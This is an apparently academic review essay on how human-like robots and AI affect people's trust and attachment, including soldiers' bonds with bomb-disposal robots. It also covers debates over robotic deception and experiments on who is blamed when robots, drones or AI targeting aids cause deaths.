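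### The pooled evidence

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 78 studies of human-likeness in robots, with about 6,000 participants in all. According to *Talking body*, they found that human-likeness had medium-sized positive effects on how people respond to robots and on how much people say they trust them. The overall gap in trust between Iris and the plain car was about the same size.

Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. The correlation was stronger for agents without a body than for physical robots, and stronger for remote interactions than for those on site. This may be because people rely on appearances when they have little chance to watch the machine work. Carter and colleagues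 cite a study that fits this explanation, in which novices trusted robots with humanlike head movements more, but only until they understood what the robots could do.

A robot's performance seems to affect trust more than its appearance does, though the evidence is limited. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) compared the effects on trust of performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and of a robot's attributes, such as its personality, its human-likeness and how close it stands. Across correlational studies, trust had a correlation of 0.34 with performance and 0.03 with attributes, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The gap was smaller in experiments, with effects of 0.71 standard deviations for performance and 0.47 for attributes, but the performance figure came from only two studies, against eight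 for attributes. Attributes also include much more than human-likeness, so 0.47 is not an estimate of how much a face or a voice affects trust.

Hancock and other researchers updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the update again found that robot-related factors mattered more than user-related ones, but some user-related factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction, also mattered.

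These averages are mostly based on what people say. Hancock and colleagues note that nearly all the studies they averaged measured trust with a single questionnaire after the interaction. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviewed studies on trust and the unease that almost-human machines can cause, and found that most still used subjective measures and gave people little real-time interaction with the machine.

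Studies that measure behaviour tend to find smaller effects of human-likeness. Carter and colleagues cite an older analysis by Yee and others of 25 studies of machines with humanlike faces, in which having a face explained about 2 per cent of the variation in both reported trust and behavioural measures. In later experiments with a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone looking for potholes and an industrial robot, human-likeness did not affect behaviour such as how much people relied on the machine. Players of an investment game preferred more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to the robots that had them. Human-likeness also had only a small effect in experiments with simulated drone strikes.

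The driving experiment shows the opposite pattern, with a clear effect on calmness but no significant effect on reported trust. This may be because calmness in a crash differs from reliance. No participant had to decide whether to follow Iris's advice when it might be wrong.

### Advice about money

Research on chatbots that give advice also raises the question of what the user already knows. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was named "David" or given a code beginning with "bot", and wrote in a warm or machine-like style. Participants then rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

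The warm style made the chatbot seem slightly more human-like, the photo had a smaller effect and the name had none. No combination of these features changed trust significantly. But people who saw the chatbot as more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for confidence in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill.

Reani and colleagues conclude that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human-like the chatbot seems. That may be right, but perceptions can't be assigned at random, and people who enjoyed the conversation could have given high ratings on every question. The design features also had little effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed. On a seven-point scale, the most human-like design scored only 0.57 points higher than the most machine-like one. Even if the correlation between perceived human-likeness and confidence in the chatbot's competence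 were entirely causal, a difference of that size would raise confidence by only about 0.12 points. So the lack of a direct effect doesn't refute their account, but it suggests that a designer would gain little from these features.

Perceived human-likeness was linked to perceived risk in two opposing ways. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like trusted its competence more, and that trust was linked to seeing less risk in its advice. This link through trust was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance (0.093 points less risk for each point of human-likeness) than among those who said they knew a lot (0.060 points less). Apart from the link through trust, human-likeness went with more perceived risk among people who said they knew a lot (0.161 points more), but not clearly among those who said they knew little (0.042 points more).

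A human-like adviser might therefore reassure beginners and make experienced investors slightly more wary. But the effects are tiny, and in the full regression the change in the direct link with knowledge was not statistically significant. Participants also rated their own financial knowledge and had no money at stake. The study did not measure whether anyone was right to see more or less risk, so it can't show that the beginners overtrusted the chatbot.

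### What a designer may conclude

A designer who wants people to use a machine should first make it work reliably. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, an armed ground robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because it had malfunctioned and moved unexpectedly. A friendly voice would not have fixed the malfunctions, and it would have made soldiers less safe if it had persuaded them to use the robot anyway.

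Human-likeness probably matters most before people have seen how well a machine performs, or when they deal with it at a distance. It can also do the most harm then to calibration, the match between trust and performance, because a car can have the same pleasant voice whether it drives well or badly. Extra trust may be an improvement if nervous drivers are refusing to use a reliable car, but not if the car often misjudges junctions. Users also differ in how they respond to human-like features. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 1,530 American adults tested, those aged 18 to 26 responded differently from older generations to a chatbot's voice and its use of "I".

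Human-likeness also has to suit the task. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of the field, reports that warmth earned more trust than competence when a chatbot was human-like, and that the reverse was true when it was machine-like. BizEd (2014) describes related work by Waytz in which people minded robots less in jobs that depend on reasoning than in jobs that depend on emotion. A face may suit a robot that greets hospital visitors but get in the way on a factory floor. Carter and colleagues mention an industrial robot whose operators found its face distracting and trusted the robot less as a result.

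The operator of a program that identifies ships or recommends targets mainly needs to know which recommendations are likely to be wrong. A hesitant tone of voice can convey that, but Carter and colleagues expect any clear signal of likely error to help, whether or not it seems human. One such signal would be a warning that the program has never been right in fog.

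## Soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots and the charge of deception

US military bomb-disposal teams send a robot to inspect or dismantle an explosive so that nobody has to walk up to it. The robots run on wheels or tracks, an operator steers them from a distance, and their makers did not design them to seem friendly. If soldiers still grow attached to them, human-likeness can't be the main reason.

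For *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. Fifteen had served in the Army and the rest in the Air Force, Navy or Marines. She found many of them through other participants and gave them all pseudonyms.

All 23 participants defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system, but many also named their robots and called them "he" or "she". Brady, an Army sergeant, called his robot Elly and said "C'mon honey" while using it to take bombs apart. Wade had a robot called Fido, and a colleague, Edison, wrote "Ed" on his robot's arm. Connor's team often slept in their truck with the robot in the aisle, and the most junior man named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle at night. Connor said the names were mostly meant to be funny and keep up morale.

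Others felt less warmly. Aaron said that if his team felt anything towards a robot, it was usually anger and frustration, because the robots lost radio contact or spun in circles for no apparent reason. Jed, a Navy team leader, said that one of his teams had named some of its robots, but the idea never came up in an older, more mature team.

Some interviewees saw the robot as part of themselves. David called it an extension of his hands, and Simon said, partly as a joke, that you could tell an operator's attitudes from the way the robot worked. This differs from attributing agency to the robot, because the attitudes Simon saw in its movements were the operator's.

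When a bomb destroyed a robot, Jed was angry, partly because he was one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was a little melancholy too, and generally happy that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben described a sense of loss, but far less than he would feel if a friend were wounded. He laughed as he told Carpenter about a friend whose robot had been wrecked by a bomb. The next day a sign appeared at the base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me?"

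Press accounts went further than Carpenter's own summary of her findings, which mentions neither love nor funerals. Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Professor of Robot Love* credits her study with revealing that soldiers fall in love with their robots and hold funerals for them, and Gizmodo's *Soldiers are developing relationships with their battlefield robots* also mentions funerals. Soldiers have told such stories elsewhere. Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* reports that some robots got funerals and others were a nuisance. Some of these funerals probably happened, but anecdotes can't show how common they were or whether the mourners were joking.

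### Whether attachment changed decisions

Carpenter asked participants whether danger to a robot had ever affected their decisions, and concluded that, by their own account, it had not. Brady answered "yes and no". He would much rather lose a robot than a person, and he didn't expect to miss a particular robot, since the team had spares. But each robot had quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and after four months with one he didn't want to learn another.

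In a University of Washington press release, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (2013), Carpenter still warned that soldiers attached to a robot might hesitate to use it. The concern is reasonable, but her interviews do not show that this happened.

The interviews also can't rule it out. Carpenter did not watch anyone at work, and people may not notice or remember a few seconds of hesitation under fire. Her interviewees took pride in setting their emotions aside during a mission, so they had a reason not to admit that a robot had distracted them. The sample was also small and not random. The interviews are good evidence that some soldiers name their robots and feel something when they lose them, but they don't show how often this happens or how it affects a mission.

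Even a recording of an operator hesitating to risk a robot would be hard to interpret, because the hesitation might not come from attachment. Brady had a practical reason to spare a familiar robot, and a team that loses its only robot may have to send a person next. To isolate the effect of attachment, researchers would need to compare operators of named and unnamed robots who face the same danger and whose robots are equally familiar and equally easy to replace.

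### The charge of deception

Robot ethicists use findings like these as premises. A typical argument against a companion robot is that people will think it has feelings, that this belief will harm them, and that the maker is responsible.

In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) objected to plans to give robot pets to lonely old people. Promotional material for Sony's robot dog Aibo called it a true companion with real emotions. Sparrow argued that owners can benefit significantly from such a pet only if they mistake it, consciously or not, for a real animal. He also argued that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, so owners who indulge the mistake do something wrong, as do companies that encourage it.

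Sparrow's argument applies even when the illusion only makes an owner happier. But it depends on the claim that the benefits come from a delusion. Researchers could test this by checking whether owners who know that the robot feels nothing benefit less. The Aibo owners who wrote about both the robot's moods and its battery suggest that affection, at least, doesn't require believing that the robot has feelings.

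Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who also works on the control of weapons, make a stronger argument in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), because it doesn't depend on Sparrow's duty or a dishonest designer. They start from the person who ends up with a false belief. Some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it, although its makers meant it only for children. In the same way, a robot deceives someone who believes that it cares about her, whatever its designers intended.

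The Sharkeys think such deception is wrong only when it does harm, for example if an old woman tells a robot secrets that it passes on to a company, or if her family visits less because the robot seems to be a companion for her. They accept that Paro, a furry robot seal, can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. When deception does harm, makers who should have foreseen it share the blame. The Sharkeys therefore want companies that sell robots for the care of small children or vulnerable adults to show first that the robots are safe, as drug companies must do with drugs. They admit that the evidence of harm to children is thin, partly because it would be unethical to raise children with robots as an experiment.

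A similar concern led to a rule drawn up at a meeting of two British research councils in 2010. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) lists it as the fourth of five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. It bars designers from using deception to exploit vulnerable users and requires a robot's "machine nature" to be transparent. A robot may still seem intelligent, as long as anyone who deals with it can find out what it is. Boden and colleagues were thinking of cases such as a toy whose manufacturer claims it has needs, so that an attached owner spends more money on it.

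The soldiers Carpenter studied knew their robots were machines. They charged the batteries and sometimes taped tools to the claws. The Sharkeys cite a later book by Carpenter as evidence that adults become attached even to remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots. But an operator who is fond of a robot and knows that it feels nothing has no false belief about its feelings, so nobody has deceived him under the Sharkeys' own definition. His case shows that being open about what a robot is doesn't prevent attachment. The Sharkeys similarly doubt that constantly reminding people that a robot is only a machine would stop them from bonding with it.

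*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) argues that policymakers need to distinguish human-likeness from anthropomorphism, because otherwise they can't tell whether to change a robot's design or address users' perceptions. A bomb-disposal robot on tracks has few human-like features to remove, so if soldiers' attachment to it were a problem, the military would have to address that attachment mainly through training.

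### Are users fooled?

One reply to the charge of deception is that users know they are dealing with a machine. According to the Sharkeys, the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its makers intentionally lead people to believe that it is a real human or animal. That rarely happens, but the definition seems too narrow, because a patient may know that Paro isn't a seal and still believe that it enjoys her company.

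Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such illusions to stage magic, in which the audience helps to create the effect. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, examines Sparrow's charge of sentimentality through a comparison with fiction. Both comparisons are close to Clark and Fischer's view that people knowingly play along. The Sharkeys accept that an informed audience can enjoy a robot knowingly, but doubt that small children or people with dementia can. This reply to the charge of deception is therefore stronger for bomb technicians than for small children.

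In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher divides robotic deception into three kinds. A robot might mislead people about the outside world, seem to have an inner state it lacks, or hide one it has. The distinction matters because a person who happily plays along with a robot's pretended affection has not agreed to let it record her secretly.

Another reply is that attachment can be useful. Wade said that he looked after Fido as well as he looked after his teammates, keeping it clean and its batteries charged. But he also gave a practical reason for this care, saying that if anything happened to Fido, he would have to approach the bomb himself. Carpenter's interviews don't show that teams with named robots worked better than teams without them.

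### What a name and a story can do

In *'Who's Johnny?'*, Darling (2015) argues that people can encourage or discourage anthropomorphism by how they present a robot, and should decide case by case. A hospital might introduce a therapy robot by name, while an army might avoid naming a robot that soldiers must be ready to sacrifice.

The experiment behind this proposal comes from *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015). The researchers showed 101 people a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that resembles an insect, then told them to hit it with a mallet and timed how long they waited before striking. The robot first moved around for some people and stayed still for others. Some read that it was called Frank, that it liked to play and that its favourite colour was red. Others read a story that called it "this object" and said it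 had been behaving oddly since it got out of the building, and a third group read no story.

| Condition | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No story | 3.53 |
| Story about Frank | 5.44 |
| Story about "this object" | 6.06 |
| Still robot, no story | 2.58 |
| Still robot, either story | 6.45 |
| Moving robot, no story | 4.44 |
| Moving robot, either story | 5.05 |

Both stories increased the delay, though each effect was only just statistically significant. The nameless story worked at least as well as the one about Frank, so a name wasn't necessary. Among people who saw a moving robot, the difference between story and no story was small and not significant. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people may have disliked the robot's insect-like movement, or that its simple behaviour didn't match the stories.

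People may hesitate to hit a robot for reasons other than sympathy, such as not wanting to break something valuable. Darling and colleagues therefore measured how much concern people generally feel for others. Those who scored high waited 6.39 seconds on average, against 3.55 for those who scored low, which supports the idea that empathy played a part. But people who weren't given a story had nothing to read, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the stories' content from the effect of reading something about the robot. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, told people to hit a humanoid robot, stopped them once they stood up to do it, and interviewed them about their thoughts and feelings. Such interviews can help explain why people hesitate.

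The experiment somewhat supports Darling's view that framing matters, but it is weak evidence about soldiers, because hitting the toy achieved nothing, whereas sending a robot to a bomb may save a life. An army also has limited control over framing, since crew members who sleep beside their robot can name it themselves.

### When the robot is part of an armed team

Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, considers teams in which soldiers work with AI systems that help them to kill, such as drones that fly alongside a piloted fighter. He argues that soldiers are likely to humanise these systems because they depend on their teammates to survive, may be lonely, and have to predict software that they don't understand. This follows from the theory of Epley and colleagues. Carpenter's interviews also fit Johnson's argument, especially about loneliness, but the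 robots in her study were unarmed and under remote control.

Johnson then argues that soldiers who humanise a system may mistake its speed and accuracy for tactical skill, and so trust it too much and check less carefully when they choose targets. They may also feel less responsible for the result. Experiments on human-likeness only weakly support the claim about overtrust, since a face or a voice affects what people say about trust more clearly than it affects how much they rely on a system. Soldiers could also overtrust a program because it is usually right, without seeing it as a teammate.

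The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. Johnson also objects that words like "ethical" suggest that a machine can reason morally, when it only produces statistical outputs, and that people may then hand moral decisions over to it. This argument is mainly conceptual, but an experiment could test part of it by describing the same system to some officers as "ethical" and to others as "compliant with its programmed rules", then counting how often each group overrules it.

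Johnson's claim about dehumanisation has the least direct support. He suggests that soldiers might come to think their machine teammates deserve more protection than enemy humans, or that power over a weaker enemy might lead them to treat people as objects. He cites an experiment in which people in positions of power were more likely to treat subordinates as a means to an end, but it did not involve soldiers working with machines. Johnson also notes that all-human teams may value their own members above the enemy, so a study would have to show that adding a machine makes this worse.

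Johnson reports that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target, and that many suffer long-term mental health problems, so distance and technology don't always make killing impersonal. Dehumanisation can also occur without anthropomorphism, for instance when software reduces people to data. Johnson calls much of his discussion "conceptual and speculative". He considers the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour anecdotal, and doesn't think it justifies a ban on human-like military AI.

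### Two harms that need different evidence

The Sharkeys separate the risks of believing that a robot cares from the risks of overestimating what it understands. A similar distinction helps with soldiers. One possible harm is that a soldier cares so much about a robot that he or she endangers a person to protect it. To test for this, researchers would have to observe choices between a robot's safety and a person's. A soldier's sadness after losing a robot doesn't show that this harm occurs, and neither does a delay in hitting a toy.

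The other possible harm is that a soldier credits a machine with abilities it lacks. Testing for this, as for any form of overtrust, requires a record of the machine's errors. Affection is a poor guide to whether a soldier overtrusts a machine, because Brady was fond of Elly and still knew her faults. Operators are unlikely to grow fond of a program that displays a list of coordinates, but they may still believe the list when it is wrong.

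## Who is blamed when a robot or a drone operator causes death

Johnson worries that soldiers who fight alongside machines will feel less responsible for killing. Onlookers may also shift some of the blame onto the machine. To study blame, researchers mostly ask people to judge fictional deaths. Many use a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which somebody can save several people only by causing the death of one.

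Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, were the first to compare moral judgements about humans and robots in a dilemma where one person could be sacrificed to save several. In two online experiments with 316 people, participants expected a robot, more than a human, to make the sacrifice. They also blamed a human more for intervening than for doing nothing, while the reverse was true for a robot.

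*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) tested whether the robot's appearance affects this difference. Participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners in a coal mine. If it stayed on its track, it would hit a wall and kill all four. Switching it to a side rail would kill one miner, who was working there in a noise-blocking headset. A repairman, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" or an AI had to decide, and either switched the train or didn't. The drawings with the story showed some participants a mechanical-looking robot and others a humanoid one, but the text about the two robots was identical.

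Participants then rated on a slider how much blame the decision-maker deserved. The table gives the average ratings from two of the three experiments. In the third, the decision-maker had to choose whether to drop a heavy cart onto the track to slow the train.

| Experiment | Decision-maker | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
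| First, neutral wording | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, no picture | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, no picture | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with picture | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human. In the first experiment, they gave it 10.3 points more blame for acting than for not acting. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a drawing of a mechanical robot makes people think of a rational machine that feels no guilt, and that people find it more acceptable for such a machine to sacrifice one person to save four.

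The evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it. The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, did not reproduce the result, because participants blamed every decision-maker more for acting. In the third, the comparison with pictures gave p = 0.08. The comparison without pictures was reported as p = 0.031, but that figure fits a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. Malle and Scheutz themselves call the effect relatively small. Participants also judged the AI, which was drawn as a stationary machine, much as they judged the human. This counts against the idea that people excuse a machine because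 it looks like one.

When the repairman switched the train, people blamed him more but also found him more intelligent and trustworthy, so blame in these experiments isn't the same as general disapproval.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites a set of more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mostly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* finds that researchers have not reached a consistent conclusion about how people judge an AI's actions.

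### A missile strike and a child

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) used a military version of the dilemma in three surveys. People read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would put a child's life at risk, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack.

Many participants did not think it made sense to judge a machine morally. Seventy-two per cent were comfortable judging the AI, but 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone. In the mine experiments, by contrast, people were less willing to judge the AI than the robots. In the third of these, 45 per cent of those who saw a picture of the AI refused to treat it as something that could be blamed, against 26 per cent for the robots. So a machine's name and setting seem to matter a good deal. Answers also depend on whether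 people are asked about wrongdoing or blame. In the first mine experiment, about 17 per cent refused to say whether a machine had acted wrongly, but about 36 per cent refused to blame it. Many of them put the slider at zero, which lowers the average even though they did not necessarily think the machine had behaved well.

Among those willing to judge, more than 80 per cent said that the pilot, the drone and the AI should each launch the missile. People therefore applied the same norm to all three, but launching or cancelling the strike affected blame differently for humans and machines. Malle and colleagues attribute this difference to the chain of command. A pilot who launches can say that his superiors approved the strike, while one who cancels may have to explain himself to them. People were less likely to think of a machine as having superiors, so they justified its decisions differently.

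That explanation is plausible and would matter for the military, because blame would then depend on how people picture the organisation around the weapon. But the half of participants who were willing to judge a drone may differ from the people who judged the pilot, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

### Whether blaming the robot lets people off

A machine's choice is explicit in dilemmas but seldom in real accidents, so Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, wrote short accounts of accidents that did not say what the machine had "decided". In one, a metal rod that a machine was moving along a production line impaled a car worker's shoulder. Some participants read that the machine was "an autonomous fabrication robot" and others that it was "a fabrication machine". Across 24 such scenarios and 145 participants, describing the machine as a robot raised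 ratings of its agency by 0.27 points and of the blame placed on it by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Blame for the manager in charge of safety hardly changed (0.03 points).

A second study with 143 people gave similar results for the machine. Its participants also thought that both robots and machines had almost no capacity to feel, so people can blame a robot without thinking that it could suffer or feel remorse.

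The third study was about a military raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer orders a technical operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot. The robot fires its machine gun in circumstances that the story leaves unclear, and a girl later dies of her wounds. The 282 participants had read either that the robot had advanced sensors, or that it had ordinary cameras, microphones and motion sensors. The descriptions also varied its other abilities and how closely a human oversaw it.

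Participants blamed the advanced robot more than the simpler one, with averages of 3.53 and 2.95 on the seven-point scale. Both are below the midpoint, so on average participants still leaned towards saying the robot was not to blame. They blamed the officer and the operator far more, and by about the same amount whichever robot was involved. The officer's average was 5.03 with the simpler robot and 5.02 with the advanced one, and the operator's was 4.90 and 4.73.

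Blaming the robot did not noticeably reduce blame on people. The study could have missed a small reduction, because it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. Participants who blamed the robot more blamed the officer slightly less (a correlation of −0.16), but there was no such link for the operator. Participants also rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone as much as they liked, unlike a court that has to divide damages between a manufacturer and an army.

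Dawtry and Callan think people blamed the advanced robot more because they saw it as more of an agent. That explanation fits their other two studies, but the advanced robot was also better equipped to recognise a girl. People might have blamed it more for that reason, just as they would blame a sentry with night-vision goggles more than one without.

For self-driving cars, by contrast, Dawtry and Callan cite several studies finding that automation reduces blame on the driver and increases blame on others, such as the manufacturer. One likely reason is that the person in a self-driving car no longer drives, whereas the officer in the raid still orders the robot in. If so, how much the public blames a drone crew would depend on how much the crew still appears to do.

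### How responsible operators feel

Operators also judge their own part in a death. The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing things to happen through one's own voluntary actions. It is distinct from attribution of agency, which concerns how the operator sees the machine.

The simplest way to measure how responsible an officer feels is to ask, but an officer who believes he ought to feel responsible may say that he does. Many researchers therefore use an indirect method. A participant presses a key, something happens a moment later, and the participant estimates the time between the two. People tend to judge the interval as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when they were passive, an effect known as *intentional binding*. Researchers take a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

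Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, defend this method as a valid measure and prefer it to direct questions about responsibility. They cite a flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, in which participants' sense of agency fell as automation increased.

Critics doubt that these time estimates measure agency. People may judge two events as closer together because they believe that one caused the other, whether or not they feel that they acted. The estimates also depend on attention, and automating part of a task changes what the user attends to. Salatino and colleagues mention a study suggesting that mental workload may contribute to the effect of automation.

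A study of obedience shows how hard the results can be to interpret. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) compared Belgian civilians and officer cadets and found that cadets had a lower sense of agency, measured indirectly, when they disobeyed orders, even if they did so to help someone. The paper suggests that the cadets did not fully see disobeying as their own act. But refusing an order is highly deliberate, so the measure may have picked up something else, such as the strain of refusing.

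A later experiment from the same Belgian military academy, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), had 36 cadets and officers play drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Attacking was clearly right in some trials and clearly wrong in others. The rest were dilemmas in which an attack would kill enemies but might harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding fire might endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. In some trials, an AI gave a recommendation after they had looked at the scenario. Participants then saw the outcome, and the researchers asked them directly how responsible they felt for the decision, on a scale from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

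The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was also slightly lower under high time pressure, at 70.8 against 73.3. These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants with an AI still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues had predicted that time pressure would make people rely more on the AI, but the only effect on decisions they report is from the type of trial. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of trials where attacking was clearly right, 2 per cent where it was clearly wrong, and 60 per cent of the dilemmas.

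*Split-Second Decisions*, another experiment with cadets and officers as drone operators, tested reliance more directly by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not make this worse. They again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when they had little time, but they seem to have adjusted their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. This adjustment is reassuring only if operators notice the errors, which was easy in these trials.

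*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports experiments in which participants chose whether to shoot, with or without AI software that helped them interpret what they saw. The software made no significant difference to their choices in fairly simple situations, where they trusted their own perception.

People may also turn to an AI because it makes them feel less responsible. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided money with someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less, and participants who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to use the AI, the comparison can't prove that using it made anyone give less. A commander who decides how much of the targeting to automate has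 a similar choice, though an operator usually does not.

### Who deserves the blame

None of these experiments can show who deserves blame. In the mine story, rewording the same facts removed the difference in how people judged the human and the robot, and what someone deserves can't depend on a researcher's phrasing. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that responsibility must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. A survey finding that most people blamed the drone would not refute this argument.

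Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody deserves the blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* that arises when a machine learns to behave in ways its makers can't predict. Sparrow, the critic of robot pets, applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. In his example, such a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not foresee the attack, and the commander who sent the weapon could not control it. Punishing the weapon would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon that leaves nobody responsible.

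One objection is that a commander who knew the weapon was unpredictable and sent it anyway is to blame, just as we blame people who take reckless risks even if they can't foresee exactly what will go wrong. Sparrow answers that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choices. The disagreement is about whether deciding to deploy a weapon is enough to make someone responsible for everything that follows.

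*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* uses self-driving cars to question whether there is a gap in responsibility. A car may do most of the driving, but its passenger chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set its safety goals, and a person supervises it and can stop it. The car therefore acts as part of a collaboration that humans lead, which suggests looking for responsibility among those humans. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that nobody has time to stop.

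Dawtry and Callan's participants blamed the officer and the operator heavily. This is evidence against a prediction that some people draw from Sparrow's gap, that the public will find nobody to blame when an autonomous weapon kills. It isn't evidence against Sparrow's own claim, which is about who deserves blame, because participants may have blamed people unfairly.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*, unfairly blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and blaming the operator similarly protects the system and its makers. Unlike Sparrow, Elish expects people to find someone to blame, though it may be the wrong person.

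The raid study is consistent with Elish's idea but doesn't establish it. Participants blamed the operator about equally whether the robot was more or less autonomous, but the story doesn't show how much control the operator had. The study also didn't measure blame for the manufacturer or the programmers, so it can't show that they escaped blame.

*Who is controlling whom?* similarly warns that in security decisions, people who keep the final say over an AI may become "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes. It considers reversing the roles, so that an AI oversees the decision and a human carries it out. This would tie each killing to the person who did it. But a soldier who fires on an AI's instructions may know no more about the target than one who approves the AI's choice, and it is hard to see why he would deserve more blame.

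### Automation bias as a defence

Public blame and criminal guilt can differ sharply. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) considers a drone patrolling a war zone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. Its operator approves its request to fire. Suppose she had information that should have made her doubt the drone, but didn't look at it because she trusted the drone too much.

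The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. A prosecutor has to prove that the operator knew the people in the car were civilians and meant to attack them. She sincerely believed they were enemy soldiers, so she is probably not guilty. Automation bias led her into a mistake of fact, and that mistake prevents the prosecutor from proving the crime rather than excusing it.

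An honest mistake can clear the operator of intent even if it was unreasonable. If trusting the drone was absurd in the circumstances, the judges may infer that she is lying about what she believed. But if they believe her, even extreme carelessness doesn't amount to intent.

To get around this, the legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that the court treat wilful blindness as knowledge. An operator would then count as knowing that a target was civilian if she thought it very probably was and avoided checking so that she could deny knowing. According to Coco, no judgment of the court has endorsed this, and the operator might still lack the intent to attack civilians. The proposal also would not cover an operator who trusted the machine so completely that it never occurred to her that the target might be civilian.

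The statute also covers attacks on military targets that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, but only if the operator judged that the harm would be excessive. If the software failed to detect the families next door and she relied on its output, she made no such judgement.

Some courts have required less than full intent. For the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, *recklessness*, which means knowingly accepting a risk, could be enough. By that standard, an operator could be guilty if she had watched the software mistake cars for military vehicles all week and then approved its next target without looking, but not if she had no reason to doubt the software. Automation bias can still protect an operator from conviction by keeping her from noticing the risk.

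It protects her least against a charge of *negligence*, which depends on whether she should have been aware of the risk. Courts usually compare her with a reasonable person in her situation, and the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, requires a gross departure from that person's standard of care. Experiments could help a court by testing whether other trained operators would also have approved the strike with the same screen and the same few seconds. If most would have, it is hard to call her conduct a gross departure from what is reasonable, and the people who gave her that screen and time limit may bear more of the blame.

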